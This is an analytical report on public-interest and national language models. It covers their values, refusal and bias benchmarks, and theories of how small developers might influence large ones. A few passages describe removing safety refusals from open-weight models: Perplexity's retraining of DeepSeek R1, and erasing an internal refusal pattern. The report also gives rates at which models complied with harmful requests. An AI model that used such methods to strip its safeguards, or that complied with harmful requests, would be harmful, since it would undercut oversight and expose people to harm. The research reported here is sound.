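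The panel also covers few developers, with four Chinese models, three Russian ones and two from Arab countries. Thousands of ratings can measure the difference between two particular models precisely, but two Arab developers are too few to show what a third would produce. The models also rated their own descriptions, so a model that rates praise as neutral would give misleading scores. Western figures are over-represented on the list. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. The results could come from the training data, the later training or both.

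The paper was later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, according to the reference list of *Prompt Governance?* (2026). The models it covers are from 2024, and nearly all come from companies. The clearest exception is Teuken, from OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded German consortium that set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Teuken was an outlier at the progressive end when prompted in French and Spanish. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a public project gave a model distinctive values. But Teuken has only 7 billion parameters, the fewest of any model whose size the paper lists, and a model that knows little about a subject may also describe it unusually.

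### Public-interest models on the same tests

The Apertus team compared its model with company and public-interest models on tests of refusal, stereotypes and local knowledge. BBQ consists of questions that draw out stereotypes about characteristics such as age, disability, gender and ethnicity, and a higher score is better. SwitzerlandQA, the team's own test, has 9,167 four-option questions in each of five languages, covering history, geography, politics, social life and insurance in all 26 cantons.

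| Model | Developer | Harmful direct requests it complied with | BBQ | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public bodies | 10.3% | 67.4 | 67.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, nonprofit | 9.7% | 76.6 | 62.2% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European consortium | 5.3% | 66.3 | 61.6% |
| Teuken 7B | German consortium | 53.3% | 57.9 | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 72.0 | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 74.5 | 71.0% |
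| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 11.6% | 78.4 | 65.6% |

Who governs a model is a poor guide to how often it refuses harmful requests. In the team's full results, 13 fully open models, nearly all from public-interest developers, complied with anywhere from 2.8% of harmful requests (ALLaM, a Saudi national model) to 53.3% (Teuken). The seven company models all complied with between 10.3% and 29.1%. Apertus, Olmo and EuroLLM complied with fewer than Llama or Gemma, but the full results don't show that public-interest developers are stricter in general. Teuken's high rate may not reflect a decision about values, because a team with little time or money for safety training would get the same result.

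Llama 3.3 70B answered 74.3% of the questions about Switzerland correctly, seven percentage points more than Apertus, the Swiss model. It also beat Apertus on the other four tests of cultural knowledge. Apertus had the best average of the fully open models on these five tests, so its emphasis on many languages did help, but not enough to make up for its weaker general ability. The tests measured what the models know about a country, which is different from whether they share its values.

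### How the Swiss charter entered Apertus

The Apertus developers tried to influence the model's values directly through a charter of eleven articles, mainly after pre-training. Only 226 of the roughly 4.2 million examples that taught the model to follow instructions were about the charter. Most of the charter's influence therefore had to come from the next stage, in which the model learned from scores given to possible answers.

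For that stage the team had about 453,000 prompts. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to select those where a good answer depends on a person's ideology, and added some from other collections. This gave 72,698 controversial prompts, or 16% of the total, and the team applied the charter only to these. The sorting matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items, so part of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as controversial. But any contested question that Qwen labelled as ordinary went to a scoring model that had never seen the charter.

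Five Llama and Qwen models then wrote answers to each controversial prompt. Some wrote in the role of an invented person and some in a role drawn from the charter. Apertus, at that point trained only to follow instructions, wrote ten more. Qwen3-32B, the judge, scored all the answers against the charter and compared the five best in pairs. The training method turned each score into a reward:

reward = number of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher ÷ 10

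An answer that beats seven of the ten gets a reward of 0.7. The best of the ten gets 1, even if all ten depart from the charter. Apertus therefore learned to prefer the most charter-like answers available rather than to meet a fixed standard.

The team also tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers worse one step at a time, for instance by adding false facts, contradictions or typing errors, and then checking whether the scores followed the order. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that it can tell a neutral answer about immigration from a partisan one, which is the kind of question the charter was for. Qwen also produced the flaws it later had to detect.

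The published evaluations don't appear to measure how closely Apertus follows the charter before and after this training. The nearest equivalent covers only the article on preventing harm. Qwen3-32B derived nine classes of harmful behaviour from that article and wrote 81 prompts, with three scenarios per class and three prompts per scenario. The team warns readers to treat most of this material as a machine-generated debug log.

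A better test is possible because the developers publish intermediate versions of the model. Researchers could ask Apertus the same contested questions before and after the charter stage, then ask Swiss residents which answers they prefer without telling them which version wrote each one. If the residents couldn't tell the versions apart, the charter would have had little practical effect.

The team's survey of residents also gives a reason to expect a modest effect, because respondents gave more weight to principles that developers anywhere would accept than to those that might make the model distinctively Swiss. They ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as most important by a wide margin, and also ranked preventing harm and keeping humans in control highly. They ranked collective decision-making, the article closest to Swiss direct democracy, relatively low, along with the article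 on handling conflicts between values.

### Stereotypes that remained

Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. The article's Arabic edition, Swissinfo's *الذكاء الاصطناعي السويسري يُظهر تحيزًا رغم جهود الشفافية*, gives two examples. When asked to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, Apertus described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. When asked to imagine a cleaner with three children who likes cooking, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodríguez.

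Two prompts can't show how often this happens, and the reporters chose descriptions that invite a stereotype. The BBQ scores are better evidence and are consistent with the reporters' results. Apertus scored 67.4, compared with 78.4 for Qwen3-32B, the model that had judged its answers against the charter. The charter's article on harm covers stereotypes, so the developers stated a value, trained for it and still ended up behind companies with no such charter. The most likely reasons are that stereotypes come mostly from the pre-training text, which the charter didn't affect, and that the other developers did more post-training.

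Users would probably not notice the charter in everyday use. The people who deploy Apertus talked to Swissinfo about translation, data protection, openness and faithfulness to sources, but none mentioned its values. Version 1.5 declines more readily when it lacks information, which fits the charter's article on verified facts, but ordinary post-training teaches that too. The charter's influence also depends partly on the host. The developers recommend a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, that includes a summary of the charter, but an organisation that writes its own instructions may leave the summary out.

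### What an adapted model inherits

More than half of national models are adapted from foreign ones, so it matters how many of the original developer's choices survive further training. Refusals are the easiest of these choices to remove. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume that anyone can reverse an open-weight model's safety training by training it further, so they filtered harmful material out of the pre-training data.

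In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 trained further to answer questions that the original avoided. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity used the list to collect some 40,000 prompts in several languages. It reported that the new version dealt openly with a test set of more than 1,000 sensitive questions and scored about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a developer can remove political refusals without damaging the rest of the model.

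Further training may not be necessary to change what a model refuses. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusal in each one. Erasing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A ministry could use this method to remove restrictions it doesn't want, but anyone who downloads the ministry's model could remove the ministry's restrictions just as easily.

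A slant in how a model describes people or events is harder to remove than a refusal, because a developer can't find it by looking for questions the model won't answer. Perplexity started from a list of censored topics. A Kazakh or Thai team that builds on Qwen would need its own list, including locally important subjects that developers in Beijing and California overlooked. Removing refusals also adds no knowledge, so if the original training data held little about a subject, the adapted model will provide little information about it.

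Buyl and colleagues tested Silma, which a Saudi company adapted from Google's Gemma. Silma's ratings were at the extreme conservative end, beside those of the Emirati model Jais, while those of Google's Gemini were far towards the progressive end. If Gemma resembles Gemini, this is indirect evidence that further training made Silma much more conservative. But Silma is an Arabic-oriented model, and Arabic prompts also made other models' ratings more conservative, so language could explain much of the difference.

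A fair test would ask the base model, the adapted model and a sample of local people the same questions in the same language. If Llama's answers were 35 points from national opinion and the adapted version's were 30, further training would have removed a seventh of the difference. Such a result would be more useful to a government than a general assurance that its model reflects national values.

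Developers who adapt an existing model rarely aim to change its values. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reviews the data summaries that EU law requires from developers. One covers Bielik, which SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, made by further training a Mistral model. According to the summary, the added data centres on Polish and EU law and administration, and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. This should improve Bielik's knowledge of Polish law and regional languages. Bielik's answers to moral or political questions that the added data doesn't cover probably still depend on choices that Mistral made.

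Even Apertus, which its team trained from scratch, could have inherited values from the Llama and Qwen models used in its charter training. Buyl and colleagues tested one of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and found it more internationally minded than its Chinese rivals. That makes it less likely that Apertus picked up the Chinese government's positions from Qwen, but nobody has published a test. The Swiss team could check by repeating the charter stage with a judge model from another country and comparing the two versions of Apertus on the same questions.

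### Effects on readers and on other developers

None of these experiments measured how the answers affect readers. Buyl and colleagues had models rate the text, and the Swiss residents in the charter survey judged principles rather than anything Apertus wrote. To measure an effect on people, researchers would have to assign users at random to different models for several weeks and then compare their opinions.

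There are reasons to expect a model's slant to have some effect on its users. Bianca Prietl, a professor of gender studies at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that users tend to trust AI because they think it is objective and neutral. She added that a recruiter may make two or three biased decisions a day, while an algorithm can make thousands in a second. Users also seldom compare two models' descriptions of the same politician, so a slant could influence them without their noticing. But Prietl's argument about scale applies mainly to models with many users, and public-interest models have few.

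The experiments also can't show whether public-interest models influence other developers. Buyl and colleagues tested each model at one point in time. Even if Google's next model moved closer to Teuken's ratings, the cause might be Teuken, a new European law or a change in Google's own training data. Evidence of influence would have to come from developers' documents, for example if a company adopted the Swiss charter or its survey method and named Apertus as the source.

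## Arguments about whether a small developer can matter

Few developers say in public whose ideas they used, so the case that small developers influence large ones rests mainly on theory. Even if models like Apertus and Olmo win few users, their developers could change the models that everyone else uses, for example by showing a regulator what is possible or by inventing a method that companies copy. Economists and political scientists developed these arguments for other subjects, such as running cities and regulating monopolies, and each depends on conditions that public-interest developers may not meet.

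### Direct and indirect effects

A developer's direct effect on the value environment is its usage share multiplied by the difference between its model's values and those of the models people would otherwise use. Its indirect effect is the change it causes in those other models, multiplied by their share:

total effect = s × D + (1 − s) × d

Here s is the developer's share of users, D is the difference in values, and d is the change in everyone else's models.

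D and d can be measured in the unit the survey experiments use, the distance in percentage points between a model's answers and national opinion. Suppose the dominant models are 35 points from opinion in some country and a national model is 5 points away, so D is 30. If 1% of people use the national model, the average distance falls by 0.3 points. If its example also leads the dominant developers to move their models one point closer, the average falls by another 0.99 points, more than three times the direct effect.

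| Usage share | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect of a one-point shift (points) | Shift in other models that would equal the direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 3.2% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.90 | 3.33 |

The share in the top row is close to Olmo 3.1 Think's share of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026. A developer that small has almost no direct effect, so nearly all of its importance depends on d.

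The value of d is an assumption, and it is hard to show that the developer caused the shift. If a national model with a 1% share has a one-in-ten chance of causing the one-point shift, the expected indirect effect is 0.1 points, a third of the direct effect. The two would be equal if the chance were about 30%. The effects also fall on different people. The direct effect is a 30-point change for one person in a hundred, while the indirect effect is a change for everyone that few people would notice. And d can be negative if a small developer's existence makes the large ones less responsive.

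### Exit and complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. Some leave (exit), and others stay and complain (voice). Exit can discipline a company even if most customers stay, as long as enough leave for managers to notice and enough remain to pay for improvements.

If one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users left, that would be 12 million people, more than the population of Switzerland. But OpenAI would have to notice the loss while its total number of users was growing, and then find out why they left. Someone who switched to Apertus because of Apertus's values would look the same in OpenAI's records as someone who switched because of price.

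Most dissatisfied users can also switch to another company's model. Someone who dislikes how ChatGPT discusses politics can use Claude, Gemini or Qwen without giving up much capability. The companies therefore already risk losing users to each other, and a public-interest developer adds to that risk only among people who object to something all the companies do, such as keeping their training data secret.

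Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken complaint. When parents who are unhappy with a public school move their children to private ones, officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Ramsi Woodcock, in a column for the business site PYMNTS, applies this to markets with a few giant firms and many small competitors. Most customers can't leave the giants, but the small firms attract the activists who would have campaigned against the giants. Similarly, the librarians, lawyers and civil servants who care most about open training data may be the first to adopt Olmo or Apertus, and may then have less reason to press OpenAI for changes. In the 1% example, this loss of pressure would cancel the direct effect if it left the dominant models just 0.3 points further from national opinion.

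The risk is smaller when the people who leave still have another way to apply pressure. A canton that adopts Apertus can still regulate the companies whose models its residents use, but an individual who switches can do little more than complain about a product they no longer pay for.

### Why variety might be worth having

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives a reason to want several independent systems even when one is the most accurate. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

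Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies when the errors in rankings meet two conditions. If two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, they prove that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms would rationally choose even though both would be better off without it.

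In an invented example of this, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. A ranking is either exactly right or in random order, and the firms' own rankings are right half the time.

| Rankings used | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own, right 50% of the time | 7.50 | 5.21 | 12.71 |
| Shared, right 53% of the time | 7.65 | 5.00 | 12.65 |
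| Shared, right 60% of the time | 8.00 | 5.00 | 13.00 |

A second firm that makes its own ranking, instead of sharing the first firm's and inheriting any mistakes in it, has another chance to spot a good candidate whom the first firm missed. But neither firm would go back to its own ranking while the other kept the shared one, because its average hire would be worth 6.31 instead of 6.33.

In this example, the harm disappears once the shared ranking is right more than about 54% of the time. The argument therefore supports an independent model nearly as good as the dominant one, but doesn't easily extend to one that trails by two years. Independent models may also make the same mistakes as other models, since their developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes use other companies' models to score answers.

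Later work on hiring markets makes the problem look less serious. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve greatly if firms anticipate one another's choices instead of all interviewing the top-scoring candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither result removes another concern that Kleinberg and Raghavan mention, that every employer may reject a person whom the shared algorithm scores poorly. Even a somewhat worse independent model could give that person a second chance.

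Another argument for variety concerns values. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which fully shares her interests. In one example, a doctor consults models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model slightly favours its sponsor's products, but if all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out when averaged.

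The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. The proof depends on what would happen if one provider switched to giving the best possible advice. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. If the result would be the same whichever provider switched, the user would gain little from a switch either, because her interests are close to an average of theirs. She must therefore already be doing almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, her loss is at most twice the error in the average, so an error of 0.03 could lower her result by up to 0.06.

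In this argument, a small developer matters because of where its model's values lie, whatever its size. Suppose, as a simplification, that the large companies' models sit at 60, 70 and 80 on some scale of values and a user sits at 40. No weighted average of the three reaches 40, but one that includes a developer at 20 can. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) similarly requires every user to have at least one provider that gives some weight to that user's interests. A Swiss developer that cares about Romansh speakers could meet this condition for them when no large company does.

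Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of models match people better than single models do. The target answers came from people for film ratings and opinion polls, but from a language model standing in for a person for 1,000 ethical scenarios. In all three tests, the best average was substantially closer to the target answers than any individual model. On the data used to choose it, the best average can't do worse than the best single model, because it could give that model all the weight, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the fact that there was one.

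The theory assumes that a user either consults every model or tests them all and picks the best, but most people use one chatbot and rarely compare. It also assumes that all providers have the same information, so it doesn't cover a developer whose system knows less than the others. If Apertus had the right priorities but gave wrong facts, a user would be right to ignore much of its advice.

### Learning by comparison

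A small developer can be useful as a comparison even if hardly anyone uses its model. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren made this argument about cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They argued that a region with dozens of overlapping local governments could work well, although reformers at the time thought it needed a single authority. They called such a region "polycentric", meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. If the governments are close together and information about their performance is public, people can compare them, which puts pressure on the worse ones.

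Ostrom and colleagues also explained why some services are harder to compare than others. A city can measure air pollution, but arrest counts are a poor measure of the quality of its policing. A model's values, like the quality of policing, are hard to measure. Comparisons between AI developers mostly use capability benchmarks, which pushes small developers to imitate large ones, as when South Korea set its national models a target based on the world's leading systems.

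They rejected any general verdict in advance on whether many centres are better than one, and they treated it as an empirical question whether formally independent centres act independently. For Apertus the answer is mixed, since public bodies govern it but a model from Alibaba scored its answers against the charter.

One of their examples suggests that a community may not need to build its own model. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, small cities near Los Angeles chose the services they wanted and could buy them from the county. A city could pay for one police car on continuous patrol, for instance, without running a police department. A canton could similarly write its own requirements for an AI system and have a company or another public body supply a model that met them.

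Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, saw experimentation as the main advantage of polycentric systems, because people can compare the costs and benefits of a policy tried in one place with results elsewhere. The Swiss charter survey and BigScience's working groups are experiments of this kind. Other developers can copy the procedures, but they can't learn much about how well the procedures worked until someone measures the model's answers before and after their use. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* adds that relying on a single set of rules puts everyone at risk if those rules fail. Even without users, a small developer can help reduce this risk by preserving alternative methods and skills, although it could replace only some of what a frontier model does.

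*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) makes comparison between firms a formal tool for regulators. A local monopoly has little reason to cut costs if the regulator sets its price to cover whatever it spends, so the paper proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms. Suppose two water companies in separate towns each spend 100 francs per household, and each receives what the other spends. If one cuts its costs to 90, it still receives 100 and keeps the difference, while the other receives only 90 and has to cut its costs too. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance how cheaply anyone can supply water.

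For AI, the equivalent would be to compare what developers disclose or which rules they follow. If a company told a regulator that nobody could apply today's opt-outs to web pages collected years ago, the regulator could point out that the Apertus team did so. This example would work however few people use Apertus. The company could reply that the rule is practical only for a weak model, and the regulator would have trouble answering, because no one has measured how much capability a model loses by following it. Shleifer's method also works for firms that differ, but only if the regulator can observe the differences, and the largest AI companies don't publish their training compute or data.

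The comparison also fails if the firms cooperate to hide what is possible. Chong and Huet (2006) modelled two firms that face each other repeatedly under such a scheme, and found that collusion is harder when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. A public-interest developer can be a poor yardstick without colluding if it avoids embarrassing a company that pays for its chips or supplies its base model. Even an independent yardstick has little effect unless a regulator or a large customer acts on the comparison.

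### What large developers have borrowed

Ai2's Tülu 3 is the best example of a nonprofit's idea becoming standard in the industry. The Tülu team named part of its training method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The model tries a problem with a checkable answer, such as 17 × 24, and a program rewards it only if the answer is right. The Decoder's *Allen AI claims its new Tülu 3 405B open source model rivals* reports that the team credited much of the model's performance to this method, which works particularly well in mathematics.

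A year later the name RLVR was in general use. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" in training language models that year. But Karpathy's example was the DeepSeek R1 paper, not Tülu 3.

It's unclear how much Ai2 influenced the large developers. OpenAI's o1-preview came out shortly before Tülu 3, and DeepSeek R1 soon after it. Lambert, who led much of the Tülu work, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the ideas behind RLVR were not new, and that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Ai2 supplied the name RLVR and published a recipe, but the large developers would probably have used similar methods anyway, perhaps a little later.

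Lambert's own case for Ai2's influence depends less on any one method than on its role in supporting other research. In Interconnects, he describes its best work as research infrastructure, because public recipes let other researchers ask precise questions about training. He mentions visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo, and argues that open research trains the next generation and sets the language people use to understand AI. This is a plausible route for influence despite Olmo's distance from the frontier, since some of those students will go on to work for large companies. However, Lambert has a strong interest in the project, and his account relies on his impressions.

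Even if the companies got RLVR entirely from Ai2, adopting the method would not transfer Ai2's values to their models. A program that checks arithmetic gives the same reward no matter who runs it. A company could use every technique Ai2 has published and still decide for itself which political questions its model answers. In the model above, d can be zero even when a developer influences how others train their models.

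A small developer can spread more of its views through a benchmark. Lambert also worked on RewardBench, a test of the scoring models that developers use in training. To test a scoring model, someone has to decide which of two answers is better, and that decision can reflect a view about refusals or tone. A company that adjusted its scoring model to do well on the test would adopt some of those judgements.

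Rules about values have occasionally spread too. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 with backing from the company Stability AI, adapted its licence from the one the BigScience community wrote for BLOOM. The licence prohibits uses such as spreading false information to harm people, but it only restricts what users may do and doesn't change the model's behaviour. Stability AI also wasn't one of the dominant developers.

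A consultation has come closer to changing a widely used model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic later said it had used one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. This is the kind of indirect effect the theory describes, though one principle among many may have changed few answers. But the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't train models. It influenced Claude by working with Anthropic, which suggests that groups that want to change the values in dominant models may not need to build a competitor.

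### The case that small developers stay marginal

The most serious objection is that small developers' models lag the frontier, probably by more than a year at release for Apertus and Olmo. The lag doesn't equally affect all the ways a small developer could matter.

| Mechanism | Does it need users? | Effect of a lag of about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Yes | Works only for tasks that the weaker model does well enough |
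| Independent decisions | Yes | The gain disappears once the shared model is much more accurate |
| Competing advisers | Yes | Fails where the weaker model lacks the necessary knowledge |
| Yardstick for disclosure and data rules | No | Still works, but companies can say the rules suit only weak models |
| Spread of training methods | No | Leaves fewer methods worth copying |
| Spread of charters and consultations | No | Little or none |

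The first three arguments have no fixed lag, in months, beyond which they fail. A customer deciding whether to switch compares the models available that day, so the score gap on the customer's own task matters more than the lag at release. Even a short lag can rule out a model for finding software vulnerabilities, while a two-year lag may not matter for translating a tax form.

Supporters of public-interest models rely on this last point. Many tasks don't need frontier capability, and Lambert expects medium-sized open models trained for particular jobs to win on price while people use frontier models for the rest. In *Sovereign AI*, an essay on how smaller nations can compete, Chau (2026) argues that frontier capability now advances faster than most institutions can put it to use. An office that hasn't yet found a use for last year's best model loses little by running an older one.

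The argument that weaker models are good enough for many tasks is stronger for institutions than for the public. A migration office can choose a separate model for translation, but most people want one assistant for homework, a broken boiler and a difficult letter, and they will choose it partly for how well it does the hardest of these. They then use the same assistant to talk about politics or family, even though a weaker model could have handled those conversations. The narrow tasks that suit small models, such as translation, also tend to be those where a model's values matter least.

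Another objection is that small developers depend on others. Funders can redirect a nonprofit, and a national model built on Llama keeps much of what Meta put into Llama. But not all theories of how a small developer can matter require complete independence. A developer that serves as a yardstick must be free to show what companies could do, and a government can fund it without controlling the results. An adviser with different values can be useful even if those values come partly from a funder, provided no other provider already represents them.

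Critics also suspect that some national models are mainly symbolic. Chau writes that the focus on owning models and computing power pushes smaller countries towards "prestige projects and symbolic autonomy". He would rather these countries control how AI behaves in use, whoever built it, by setting rules for it, testing it and keeping the ability to switch models. He says the cheapest ways to shape a model's behaviour are to give it instructions and design the work around it. Further training costs more but has lasting effects, and full training is the slowest and most expensive option. Samira Gazzane argues in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) that only countries already in a strong position can spread their models or governance frameworks abroad. She sees sovereignty for most other countries as a way of managing dependence.

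A symbolic model could do harm if it replaced other action. A minister could cite a national chatbot that few people use as proof of having dealt with foreign control of AI, and a company could cite it as evidence that users have a choice. Researchers could test for this by checking whether officials and companies mention public-interest models when they argue against new rules.

Chau's approach would probably affect people in a small country sooner than training a new model would, because it applies to AI systems they already use. But it depends on someone else continuing to supply suitable models, and he recommends keeping open-weight ones as a fallback. It also gives a government few ways to check a supplier's claims about its training data. A fully open model gives the government a working example to compare with, even if it never uses that model to answer questions from the public.
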